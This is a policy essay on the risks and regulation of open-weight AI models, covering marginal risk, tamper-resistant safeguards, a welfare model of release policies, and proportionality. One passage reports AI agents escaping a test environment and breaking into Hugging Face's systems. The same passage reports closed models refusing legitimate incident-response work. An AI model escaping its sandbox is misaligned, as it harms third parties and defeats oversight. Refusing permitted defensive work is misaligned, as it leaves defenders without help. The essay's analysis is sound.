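If a model made each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it would add 4,000 deaths on average. The real chances may be far smaller, and the trial did not measure anyone's chance of starting a pandemic. But the example shows why a statistically insignificant result gives only weak reassurance when the harm is catastrophic.

The trial also measured the effect of AI in general, since the participants used closed models. Its results are still relevant to open weights, because people can run open models without filters too. Some open models also refuse less to begin with. In a separate assessment, CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it was compared with.

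### Misuse so far

Criminals already use open-weight models to hack. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that attackers were combining hacking software originally written for security testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run as a service.

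The resellers make it hard to say how much of the rise is due to openness. Some attackers who downloaded an open model would otherwise have bought illegal access to a closed one. Others might have given up because of the price or the risk of losing the account. To attribute a share of the attacks to openness, investigators would need to know which model each attacker used and what the attacker would have done without it. The hacking software also contributed to the rise, because it lets a model carry out a long attack with little supervision.

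Johnson also reports that the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI. Eric Loui, an analyst there, told a conference in November that the safeguards on older open models such as DeepSeek's were easy to overcome. He described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker chose the target and simply asked a model to find a way in. The model found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. An attack like this should be classed with ransomware in hospitals, even if it begins as an ordinary break-in, because it could disrupt patients' treatment.

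*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC did not think the tools gave a typical attacker any new ability. The tools did make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The attackers exploited weaknesses that security teams already knew about, and ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. This strengthens the case for requiring hospitals and other likely targets to protect themselves. It also makes these attacks a weaker reason to block new models, since the attackers carried them out with tools they already had.

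The harm from sexual images is easier to attribute to openness. Kapoor and colleagues cite several real incidents in which people made such images with open models. Having the weights made this easy because it let people fine-tune a model on one person's photographs and remove its safeguards. People made such images before these models existed, so openness does not explain all of the harm, but it greatly reduced the skill required. The harm to victims is severe and only partly reversible.

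This evidence dates from early 2024, and the open image models of that time are still in circulation. Someone who wants to make a sexual deepfake can use one of them, so a new general-purpose image model may add very little risk, and blocking it would protect few people. A ban on only the versions tuned for sexual images could still help, because those versions make the abuse easy for people without technical skill.

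### When each release excuses the next

The image models show a problem with measuring each release against what already exists. Earlier releases did harm, but they are now part of the baseline, so a new model that could do the same harm looks almost safe.

The developer Reflection used Kimi K3 as a baseline when it tested how much its Beam model would help a beginner plan a biological weapon. The trial, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), was small and done on paper, without laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model gave beginners material help. That conclusion is too confident because the trial, as Reflection acknowledges, was too small to produce a statistically significant result.

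Kimi K3 was a sensible baseline for Reflection's own decision, because an attacker could download it whether or not Reflection published Beam. But if Beam is slightly more helpful to attackers, the next developer can compare its model with Beam, and the one after that can use the next model. Suppose each release makes the total risk 10 per cent higher than the last. After 24 releases the risk would be almost ten times what it was at the start:

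1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8

No developer would have increased the existing risk by more than a tenth. Something similar could happen with hacking. Kimi K3 scored eight points higher on ExploitBench than GLM-5.2. Five more gains of that size would take open models to 72 per cent, close to what the leading American models scored in July.

The problem can arise with only two releases. Suppose two companies plan to publish equally dangerous models in the same week. Each can truthfully say that its release will add almost no risk if the other goes ahead. A regulator that accepts this argument from both will allow a large increase in risk that it could have prevented by blocking both.

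Defenders of the marginal-risk argument can reply that it is still correct for each decision. If a dangerous model is already public, blocking a similar one deprives honest users of the new model and leaves attackers with the old one. This reply is strong when the regulator controls only one release, for instance because the other developer is abroad. It is much weaker when applied to a law that covers all the releases, since such a law could stop the earlier ones too.

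Lawmakers could deal with this by choosing a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do on the day a law took effect, and setting a limit on the total increase. With 10 per cent steps and a limit of twice the original risk, the first seven releases would pass and the eighth would fail:

1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95

1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14

The eighth developer could fairly complain that its model adds proportionally no more risk than the others did. Blocking the model would not reduce the existing risk, but it would stop the risk from growing, provided the regulator also blocked later models that would exceed the limit. A regulator could reduce the unfairness by announcing the limit at the start and tightening the rules gradually as the total risk approached it.

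The limit should apply to harm instead of a model's test scores, because harm also depends on defences, which change. If clinics fix the old flaws in their systems, a model that is 10 per cent better at hacking may cause no more damage than the last one. The regulator should then measure the risk again before blocking a release. Defences against pandemics may take years to improve, so small increases in risk are more likely to add up. For pandemic risk, a developer should have to show how much its model adds to the original risk, as well as how it compares with the most recent release.

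## Whether safeguards survive release, and what can be done after a dangerous one

Publishing a more capable model would not add to the risk of a pandemic if the model could not help anyone cause one, even after strangers had altered it. In the earlier example of 1,000 would-be hospital attackers, an open-weight model had to be one-twentieth as helpful as a closed one to cause no more harm, because the closed service stopped 95 per cent of the attackers. If a safeguard inside the published weights stopped the same share, the two models could be equally capable. Regulators would then have fewer releases to block and much less reason to treat open weights more strictly. But if anyone can remove the safeguards, a regulator has to judge the model as though it had none.

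Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, try to remove dangerous knowledge from it after training, or keep that knowledge out of the training data. The evidence so far favours keeping it out.

### Refusal training

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but does not remove the knowledge needed to answer them. A team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, built a standard set of tests called TamperBench to measure how well models withstand alteration. According to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, the team tested 21 popular open-weight models and got past the safeguards of every one.

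That does not make all 21 models dangerous. A model with no useful information about pathogens is no more help to an attacker once it stops refusing. The AI company Thinking Machines relied on this reasoning when it published its Inkling models in 2026. It made versions that would comply with harmful requests and tested their biological, chemical and hacking abilities. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published by the company, explains that these versions gave no more help than existing open-weight models, so the company judged the release acceptable even though refusals were not a lasting safeguard. The company acknowledges that this reasoning will stop working when its models get better.

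Few developers report such tests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. The developers of six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind. Only OpenAI reported testing deliberately altered versions, for gpt-oss, and none mentioned training designed to resist tampering. Some developers may have done such testing or training without reporting it, but outsiders cannot check.

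### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning methods try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, so that the developer doesn't have to repeat the expensive training. But Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack these methods, even the best withstand only several hundred steps of further training, each a small adjustment to the model's weights. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Tse and colleagues cite research suggesting that unlearning hides knowledge instead of deleting it.

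These safeguards can also fail by accident. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) gave some models a safeguard of this kind, but it soon stopped working when they trained the models further on ordinary text unrelated to dangerous biology.

### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* mainly tested whether a model would stay ignorant of material it had never seen. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full collection of text and others on a filtered one.

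The filter searched each document for terms linked to dangerous biology. A strict version removed every document with at least two such terms, which was 8 to 9 per cent of the total. A less strict version used a small language model to check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The checking took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

To avoid working with real weapons information, O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on related but harmless biology. On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of scientific text. The filtering remained effective, and lasted more than ten times as long under this kind of training as safeguards added after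 a model was trained.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that an attacker who can run a few hundred can probably run more. They expect good training material to be harder to get. The material and test questions in their study had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to create. That is about 0.4 per cent of the cost of a model that took $50 million to train, so the filter would fail Harris's standard, under which restoring a dangerous ability should cost almost as much as training a similar model. But that standard may be too strict here, because choosing the right material takes expertise, and a group with that expertise needs less help from the model.

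The filter did not stop the models from using information they were given. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models could answer them when given the relevant summary. *Deep Ignorance* also tested safeguards that made the models worse at using such material, but no combination of defences withstood the strongest attack. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists outside information as a limit on what safer training can guarantee.

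How much this matters depends on what the attacker already has. Someone who can easily find the right paper could read it without a model, but someone who has the paper and doesn't understand it might gain much more from a model's help. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of how well a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject can search for and use information about it in realistic work. Human experts search better than beginners, so a filtered model may well be a worse assistant than an unfiltered one, even with internet access.

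The models in the study were also much weaker than Kimi K3, and Thinking Machines warns that a more capable model might infer the missing facts. Results outside this study are also mixed. Casper and colleagues mention research in which one filtering method did not work on gpt-oss.

Filtering looks most promising against an engineered pandemic, because much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of particular experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents. It looks much less promising against phishing, because fraud requires no such knowledge. Hacking is a harder case, because attackers and security teams need much of the same knowledge of software. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering does little to prevent general behaviour such as producing abusive text.

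### Modular training

Filtering takes knowledge away from vaccine researchers as well as attackers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, describes an attempt to avoid this by storing sensitive knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can delete.

Researchers added a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trained on a virology paper, it could draw on its general knowledge, but the training mainly changed the virology module. Deleting that module later removed most of what the model had learned about virology. A developer could publish the weights without the module and offer the complete model to vetted laboratories through a closed service.

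Roland and colleagues tried this on a model of 800 million parameters, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. Each module could be kept or deleted, so a single training run produced 2⁴ = 16 versions, whereas filtering would have needed a separate run for each. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering, and the missing knowledge was about as hard to restore.

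They also compared seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. At larger sizes, models without the virology module fell further behind complete models of the same size. That is encouraging, but the larger models without the module still had more knowledge of virology than the smaller ones.

Kimi K3 has 560 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiments. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in Claude and may never do so. The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did practical tasks. Some dangerous knowledge may also be impossible to separate from general knowledge, and a model without its virology module could presumably still use a virology paper that someone gave it.

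### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues set out 16 technical problems that researchers would need to solve to manage open-weight models well. They fall into five groups.

| Area | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | 3 | Can a model learn dangerous abilities from harmless text? |
| Training models to resist tampering | 3 | How can a model avoid using dangerous information from outside? |
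| Testing altered models | 4 | Which alterations reveal the worst that a model could do? |
| Releasing in stages | 3 | Can a developer safely keep part of a model on its own computers? |
| Tracing published models | 3 | How can a hidden mark in the weights survive later changes? |

Companies have limited reason to work on these problems, because a durable safeguard is expensive and mostly protects people who are not their customers. A regulator could give them a stronger reason by letting a developer publish a more capable model if its safeguards survived a determined attack by independent testers. At present this would help few developers, and the regulator would have to repeat the test as methods of attack improved.

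### Why removable safeguards still help

Many people who misuse a model put little effort into it. A teenager who asks for a sexual image of a classmate may give up when the model refuses. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* argues that filters supplied with a model can protect against accidents and unskilled misuse, even though anyone can switch them off. A small company can also build these filters into its own product.

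But Casper and colleagues report that people have already published thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled. Someone who can't remove safeguards themselves only has to find one of these models, so removable safeguards are less useful when hosting sites make altered copies easy to find. They are much less useful against someone planning a pandemic, who is unlikely to give up after one refusal.

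### Removing the files

If a developer publishes a model and learns a month later that it is far better at attacking hospitals than the tests suggested, it is too late to withhold the model. But other people can still interfere with an attack at several points between the download and the harm.

A hosting platform can delete the files and any altered versions it finds. This slows the spread, especially among people who would not look elsewhere. Kimi K3's files would take about 35 hours to download at 100 megabits per second, so deleting them on the first day would stop some home users. A well-equipped group with a connection ten times as fast would need three and a half hours, and would probably finish before the files were deleted. The UK AI Security Institute also suggests replacing the dangerous model with a safer version, to make the old one obsolete sooner. Honest users might switch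 to it, but an attacker would have no reason to.

Altered copies are hard to find among the many models online. Casper and colleagues say that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify models that break their rules, and that changing a model can erase the marks meant to identify it. Platforms also have more power over registered users who upload models than over people who download them, according to Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which followed a 2024 workshop with the software platform GitHub.

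Removing a released model works best when the harm depends on casual users finding a specialised tool. It could spare many people from image models tuned to undress them, but would barely affect a criminal gang that already has a copy of a hacking model.

### Duties on cloud companies

Large models need hardware that most people have to rent. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026), who runs the online counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, argues that companies that run models for customers should make proportionate checks on anyone who makes large-scale use of versions without safeguards. A company that found a customer using a model to attack hospitals could close the account, which would restore some of the control that the developer gave up by releasing the model.

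This could interrupt a ransomware gang running a model the size of Kimi K3, but it would not affect a gang running a small model on its own computer or a foreign state with its own data centre. Hadley calls a model's size a "logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because someone in a permissive country could run the model and sell access to everyone else.

The checks could also reduce the privacy that makes open weights useful. A clinic that rents a server to keep patient data away from the developer will not want the cloud company to read the data instead. Checking customers' identities and investigating reports of abuse would intrude less than reading every request, but would catch less misuse.

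### Warning and patching

If a model is good at finding a certain kind of flaw, hospitals and software makers can fix those flaws before attackers exploit them. A fix works whichever model an attacker uses, so it remains useful after the next model is released. Defenders can also use the published model to look for the flaws, as the industry letter argues.

Thinking Machines recommends staged release partly so that defenders can patch their systems first. If a released model turns out to be dangerous, defenders no longer have this head start. A large bank may install a fix that night, but a rural clinic may not even read the warning and needs somebody to install the fix for it. A government that only issues a warning will therefore mostly protect organisations that were already fairly safe.

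Patching can prevent deaths from ransomware and from attacks on the power grid, but it has no equivalent for a new virus.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who wants to build a virus may need to order DNA from a company that makes it. The company can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it. A proposal in Transformer for more rigorous screening described such orders as one of the critical points where biology needs closer oversight.

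Screening can work even if the attacker has an excellent model with no safeguards, because the company controls something the attacker needs. In the earlier example, 100 people caused an average of 10,000 deaths, and a model that made each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed raised the average to 14,000. If screening stopped half of all attempts, the average with the model would fall to:

14,000 × 0.5 = 7,000

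That is lower than before the release. But screening without the release would have lowered it to 5,000, so the model still adds 2,000 deaths. The developer cannot take credit for the screening, though the screening halves the harm the release adds.

Screening DNA orders gives weak protection if some suppliers do not do it, because an attacker needs only one of them. Screening also cannot stop an attack that does not require ordered DNA, and checking orders against a list of known dangers may miss a new one. A state with its own laboratories can avoid commercial suppliers.

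### Criminal law and tracing

After a dangerous release, criminal law still deters fraudsters much better than people planning a pandemic or working for a foreign state. It could be more useful if legislators made it a crime to publish a version of the model that someone has knowingly tuned for abuse. This would be easier to enforce than a ban on downloading the original model, because the publisher often has an account on a hosting platform and wants other people to find the file.

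Hidden marks in a model's weights or output may help investigators establish which model an offender used. The UK AI Security Institute compares such tracing to fingerprinting, which is useful even though some criminals avoid leaving prints. Tracing cannot undo the harm from a crime, but it can lead to an arrest before the offender commits another. The same evidence could help a victim sue the developer.

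### Defence and recovery

If an attack succeeds, the damage depends on how well its targets can cope. A hospital that can work on paper for a week can keep treating patients while its computers are down. An electricity company with spare transformers can restore power in days instead of months. Early detection of a new disease gives health officials time to isolate patients and start work on a vaccine.

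These preparations also help against ordinary breakdowns and natural epidemics, so they are worth some expense even if no attack comes. Most take years, but a model can spread in a day, so a government that waits for a dangerous release before buying power transformers or improving ventilation will be too late for the first attacks.

### Preventing irreversible harm when the release stands

Some irreversible harms can still be prevented after a model is released. Patients die in a ransomware attack because the hospital cannot treat them, and the hospital can protect its ability to treat them without controlling the model. Much the same is true of the power grid. Sexual deepfakes are harder to prevent because the victim has no system to secure, so she depends on platforms to remove the tools and on the law to deter people from using them.

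Several imperfect measures together can stop most attacks. If three independent measures each stopped 80 per cent of attackers, 8 out of 1,000 would still succeed:

1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 8

The real number would probably be higher, because a person skilled enough to get past one measure is more likely to get past the others. Eight successful attacks on hospitals could kill people, but far fewer than hundreds of attacks would. Against pandemics, where one success is too many, these measures are a poor substitute for keeping the weights private. They are still essential, because DNA screening and disease detection also protect people against models that a foreign developer has already published.

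## Whether withholding a model delays attackers or defenders

Warnings, patches and DNA screening work better if defenders have time to prepare. A developer can give them time by keeping a dangerous model's weights private, but this helps only if attackers have to wait too. Withholding a model can delay some defenders more than some attackers. For example, a foreign intelligence service may be able to steal the weights or build a similar model, while a volunteer who maintains a widely used program has to wait until somebody publishes one.

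Commey examines this problem with a welfare model, a set of equations that adds up everyone's benefits and harms from a release. The numbers are illustrative, not measured, so the equations cannot settle whether a developer should publish a particular AI model, but they do show which facts the decision depends on.

### Three groups and four policies

Commey divides the people who might use a dangerous AI model into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if the developer withholds the model, meaning any other model good enough for the task. They might steal it, distil it, buy access through a reseller or download it from a foreign developer. Opportunistic attackers make little effort and act mainly when a model is free and easy to use. Dispersed defenders are the many software maintainers, companies and public bodies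 that protect their own systems.

The developer chooses among four policies:

- **Closed access:** people can use the model only through a service the developer controls.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model first, and the developer publishes the weights later.
- **Safeguarded release:** the developer publishes the weights at once, with default safeguards.
- **Minimal release:** the developer publishes the weights at once, with few safeguards or none.

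Sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards, so the last two policies are equivalent for them. In Commey's baseline figures, safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse but make defensive work 13 per cent less effective.

### Who loses more access

While the developer withholds the model, each group finds a substitute at a rate of λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. In the baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, who wait 1.05 years on average, and 0.70 for defenders, who wait 1.43 years.

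Commey also gives less weight to later years. The discount rate, ρ, is 0.35 a year, so access a year from now counts for about 70 per cent as much as access today. At that rate, permanent access starting today is worth:

1/ρ = 1/0.35 ≈ 2.86

The unit is a year of access at today's value. If a group has to wait T years for a substitute, the value falls to e^(−ρT)/ρ. Nobody knows T in advance, but averaging over all the possible waits gives the group's discounted access, A:

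A = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

For sophisticated attackers and then for defenders, this comes to:

0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30) ≈ 2.09

0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05) ≈ 1.90

Withholding the model therefore leaves the attackers with more access than the defenders. To see when this happens in general, subtract A from 1/ρ, which gives the access a group loses because the developer withheld the model:

1/ρ − A = 1/(λ + ρ)

A larger λ always makes this loss smaller. Restriction therefore gives sophisticated attackers an access advantage if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do, whatever the discount rate. In the baseline, the attackers lose 0.77 and the defenders lose 0.95.

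Withholding the model may still be right, because sophisticated attackers take more than a year on average to find a substitute, and a hospital could use that time to install backups. The result also leaves out opportunistic attackers, who rarely look for substitutes. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). After one year, that is 39 per cent for sophisticated attackers, 50 per cent for defenders and nearly 100 per cent for opportunistic attackers. Publishing the model therefore helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers, but it helps opportunistic attackers most.

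How useful the model is to each group matters too. In one of Commey's examples, sophisticated attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders (λ is 2 for them and 0.5 for defenders), but the model is five times as useful to them. After a year, publication has still added slightly more to the attackers' abilities:

5 × e^(−2) ≈ 0.68

1 × e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61

### Giving defenders a head start

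A defender-first window is a form of staged release. It protects people only if defenders finish installing their protections before attackers find a substitute for the model and before the developer publishes the weights.

Let μ be the rate at which the selected defenders put protection in place, τ the length of the window in years, and λ the sophisticated attackers' rate. The probability that the window works is:

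μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if there were no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes within the time limit.

Commey gives an example in which a one-year window is almost useless. The deployment rate is 0.5, so defenders need two years on average, and the attackers' rate is 4, so they need three months:

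0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)) ≈ 0.11

A one-year staged-release window works about 11 per cent of the time. Extending it indefinitely would barely help, because attackers are usually faster than defenders. If the government instead helped defenders deploy eight times as fast, the one-year window would work about half the time. A regulator who wants a staged release to protect hospitals should therefore put more effort into getting patches installed than into negotiating a longer delay.

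The formula treats all defenders as one typical organisation and leaves out the chance that a recipient leaks the model. The choice of recipients also matters. According to the security and law publication Lawfare, Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model to a select group of cyber defenders and released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with stricter safeguards. Anthropic did not publish the weights of either version. If it had planned to do so a year later, the selected companies might have been ready while a rural clinic was not. Commey recommends tying publication to milestones, such as tested patches and help for organisations that could not install them alone, which is better than setting a fixed date if somebody checks that the milestones are met.

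### What the simulations found

Commey gave each policy a welfare score equal to its benefits minus its harms, with later years discounted. All the scores were negative at baseline, so the best policy was the one closest to zero. Commey then varied 13 of the inputs, including the rates, the amount of misuse and the benefits of openness, to create 2,048 other cases.

| Policy | Score at baseline | Share of the 2,048 cases in which it scored best |
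|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded release | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Closed access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimal release | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The best window at baseline lasted 1.72 years. Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum the simulation allowed.

The percentages also depend on which cases the researcher tries, so they are not probabilities. Adding cases with severe misuse makes closed access come out best more often, however likely severe misuse is in reality. Commey repeated the exercise with narrower and wider ranges for every input. Closed access came out best in 7.7 per cent of cases with the narrow ranges and 32.3 per cent with the wide ones, where it almost tied with safeguarded release at 33.4 per cent. Advocates and opponents of open weights could each quote the figure that suits them, but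 neither figure is evidence about a real model.

The simulations are more informative about which inputs matter. Closed access won only 2.5 per cent of the time in the quarter of cases with the least opportunistic misuse, but 38.2 per cent in the quarter with the most. The attackers' speed made less difference, with closed access winning 25.3 per cent of the time in the slowest quarter and 12.9 per cent in the fastest. People who argue about whether China already has a comparable model may therefore be neglecting the more important question of how many ordinary criminals a release would help.

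One of Commey's baseline assumptions strongly favours openness. Commey sets defensive reach, meaning how widely defenders take part, at 1 for an open release and 0.18 for closed access, a more than fivefold difference. It is reasonable to assume that open release brings in more defenders, because a volunteer may know an obscure program that no large security company examines, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

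The baseline also assumes that everyone can use published weights immediately. A state agency could run a model the size of Kimi K3, but few clinics could. When Commey added delays between publication and effective use, releasing the model immediately with safeguards was better than giving defenders access first only if defenders put the weights to use sooner than sophisticated attackers did.

### Where irreversible loss enters

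The score for an open release subtracts I, the losses that arise because nobody can recall the copies, and counts ordinary misuse elsewhere. If G is everything else society gains from immediate release compared with closed access, release is better only when G is greater than I.

G rises as sophisticated attackers get faster, because closed access then does less to hold them back. But it has a ceiling, which it reaches when the attackers already have a substitute and withholding the model does not delay them at all. Suppose that in this case publication brings extra benefits of b a year to users, lets defenders prevent harm of d a year, and adds opportunistic misuse of m a year. If these amounts stay constant, the ceiling is:

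G = (b + d − m)/ρ

If the irreversible loss, I, is larger than G, closed access is better at every attacker speed. For example, with invented values of 0.3 for b, 0.5 for d and 0.1 for m, G is 0.7/0.35, or 2. An irreversible loss of 3 would then make closed access better even if every hostile state already had an equivalent model, because someone without one could still cause the loss.

In the full simulation, the yearly amounts change as defenders find their own substitutes. With Commey's baseline values, the ceiling for safeguarded release is then about 1.22. The baseline irreversible loss is 0.38, and even the widest range stops at 0.90, so the simulations never tried a loss large enough to rule out release at every attacker speed in the baseline. Open release does well in them partly because they leave out the catastrophes its opponents worry about most.

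The units of I are arbitrary, so nobody can convert an expected number of deaths into a value of I without deciding how much each death should count. Commey accepts this and leaves users of the formal model to supply the social cost of a catastrophe. The argument about whether attackers or defenders wait longer could decide the matter for ransomware, but the choice of I will usually decide it for an AI model that might help someone start a pandemic.

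Discounting also makes the defender-first window look better than it should. Discounting over the 1.72-year wait before publication reduces the irreversible loss to 55 per cent of its original value, a saving of about 0.17. The window beat immediate safeguarded release by only 0.045, so it would have done worse without that saving. Delaying a pandemic by 21 months has some value, but it is hard to justify counting the pandemic as little more than half as bad.

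Closed access can also cause lasting losses, such as when someone steals the developer's data or a government takes control of the service. Commey's baseline sets these losses at zero, and raising them reduced the share of cases in which closed access was the better option from 25.8 to 12.7 per cent.

### Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, a closed-model developer's test harmed a third party, Hugging Face, which used an open-weight model to investigate. AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 9 and 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The company's security staff had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions which had done damage, which were decoys, and which passwords and access keys the attacker had touched.

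According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first sent the data to leading models through commercial services. The data contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini reports that the models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused a large part of the work.

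Hugging Face then ran Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The stolen credentials in the log also stayed on its systems, which would have been impossible with a commercial service even if it had accepted every request.

Hugging Face did not yet know who had attacked it. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had reduced its models' refusals to test how well they could hack, and they had escaped the test environment to look for the answers in Hugging Face's database. The attacking agents therefore ran on advanced models with few safeguards, while the defender's commercial models refused to help. Commey describes the same imbalance, but here it arose from an accident rather than a criminal's search for a substitute.

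A closed developer can reduce the imbalance between attackers and defenders without publishing weights. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a trusted access programme. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, this lets Hugging Face use OpenAI's best models without the restrictive filters. Anthropic's verification programme covers incident response and malware analysis, and independent researchers and volunteer maintainers can apply. But an organisation that applies only after an attack has begun may be approved too late, and even an approved organisation has to send its data to the provider.

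Commey suggests that operators of critical infrastructure keep a vetted model on their own computers, and adds that the developer need not publish it. For example, a hospital network could receive the weights under contract. That would solve the problems of refusals and privacy, though each extra copy of the weights would increase the risk that they leak.

### What the incident cannot show

The incident is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can block legitimate defensive work. It is much weaker evidence of how often they do so, or of how long Hugging Face would have waited for an exemption. Nobody gave the same log to an unfiltered closed model or to a team of human analysts, so it is unknown how much difference GLM-5.2 made. Most hospitals lack the AI engineers and suitable hardware that Hugging Face has, so they may not be able to use an open model in the same way.

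The attack came from models that OpenAI had never released as open weights, so it doesn't show how much open weights help attackers. A criminal can download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did. To tell whether its release helps attackers or defenders more, someone would have to count both the break-ins it makes possible and the investigations it speeds up.

GLM-5.2 was also already public, so the incident supports letting defenders keep the open-weight models they have, but it does not show that a developer should publish a more dangerous one. Hugging Face advised other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own machines, and said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial services.

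### Whether broad access favours defenders

In a statement published by OpenAI, Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". The industry letter published by Microsoft likewise argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have.

When US export controls led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, security experts led by Alex Stamos, once Facebook's chief security officer, asked the government to lift the controls. They believed the restriction hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders must assume their adversaries already have the best models or ones almost as powerful.

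Assuming that every attacker already has a substitute is sensible for a company planning its defences, because being too careful does little harm. It is a poor assumption for a regulator deciding whether to allow a release, because withholding a model will then always look pointless, and the harm from people who had no substitute will not count. The June dispute was also about access to closed models, so the experts could get what they asked for without anyone publishing weights.

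Dario Amodei doubts that broad access favours defenders, and his main example in Anthropic's reply to the letter is biology. It is less clear who benefits in hacking. Finding a possible attack often takes less work than checking that a patch works and installing it everywhere, which favours attackers, but a single patch can protect everyone who installs it. The letter's claim is therefore most plausible for flaws that defenders can fix quickly, and least plausible for flaws in old equipment at a clinic with nobody to maintain it.

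The tests that Amodei wants before release can establish what a model can do, and perhaps how useful it is for attack and for defence. Someone has to collect separate data on how soon a criminal gang would find a substitute and how many months a clinic takes to install a patch, because these depend on people and institutions, which the tests don't measure.

### What would have to be measured

Commey identifies six quantities that nobody has measured:

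- how long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route
- how long it takes different defenders to get a substitute they can legally use, and what it costs them
- how long defenders then take to turn access into tested, working protection
- how many attackers would act only because a model was public, and how much harm they would do
- how much extra protection comes from letting more people take part, and whether turning a model's abilities into an attack costs less than turning them into protection
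- how often closed services refuse legitimate defensive work, how long an exemption takes, and whether sensitive data can stay with the defender

Some of these would be fairly easy to find out. Developers of closed models could count the exemptions that security teams request and how long each takes, and a regulator could require them to publish the figures. Repair times might come from Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House announced in July 2026 to check AI-assisted reports of software flaws and pass them to defenders. According to Commey, the announcement gave no repair times.

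How quickly attackers get access to a model is hardest to measure, because intelligence services and gangs do not report when they obtain one. Open-weight models trail closed models at hacking by four to seven months, but this gap is only a rough guide to when attackers get a comparable model. A particular gang might have stolen access to the closed model earlier, or lacked the hardware to run the open-weight one until later.

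Police records of which models arrested offenders had used would help with opportunistic attackers, although they would miss the people who were never caught.

A regulator should also measure these quantities separately for different kinds of defender. If banks install a patch in a day and rural clinics take a year, a release timed to the average of about six months would come long after the banks were ready and six months before the clinics were.

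## When a prohibition is disproportionate

Many courts use a proportionality test to judge whether a restriction has gone too far. If tests show that a new model could help attackers shut down clinics, and the clinics need a year to patch their systems, a government has a good reason to delay the model's release. It has no reason yet to ban a translation model or to stop a bank from using a Chinese model.

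### The four steps of the test

The UK Supreme Court set out a widely used version of the test in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013). When a measure restricts somebody's rights, the court considers four points:

1. Legitimate aim: the purpose is important enough to justify restricting a right.
2. Effectiveness: the measure helps to achieve that purpose.
3. Necessity: no less restrictive measure would achieve it about as well.
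4. Balance: the good the measure does outweighs the harm to the people it restricts.

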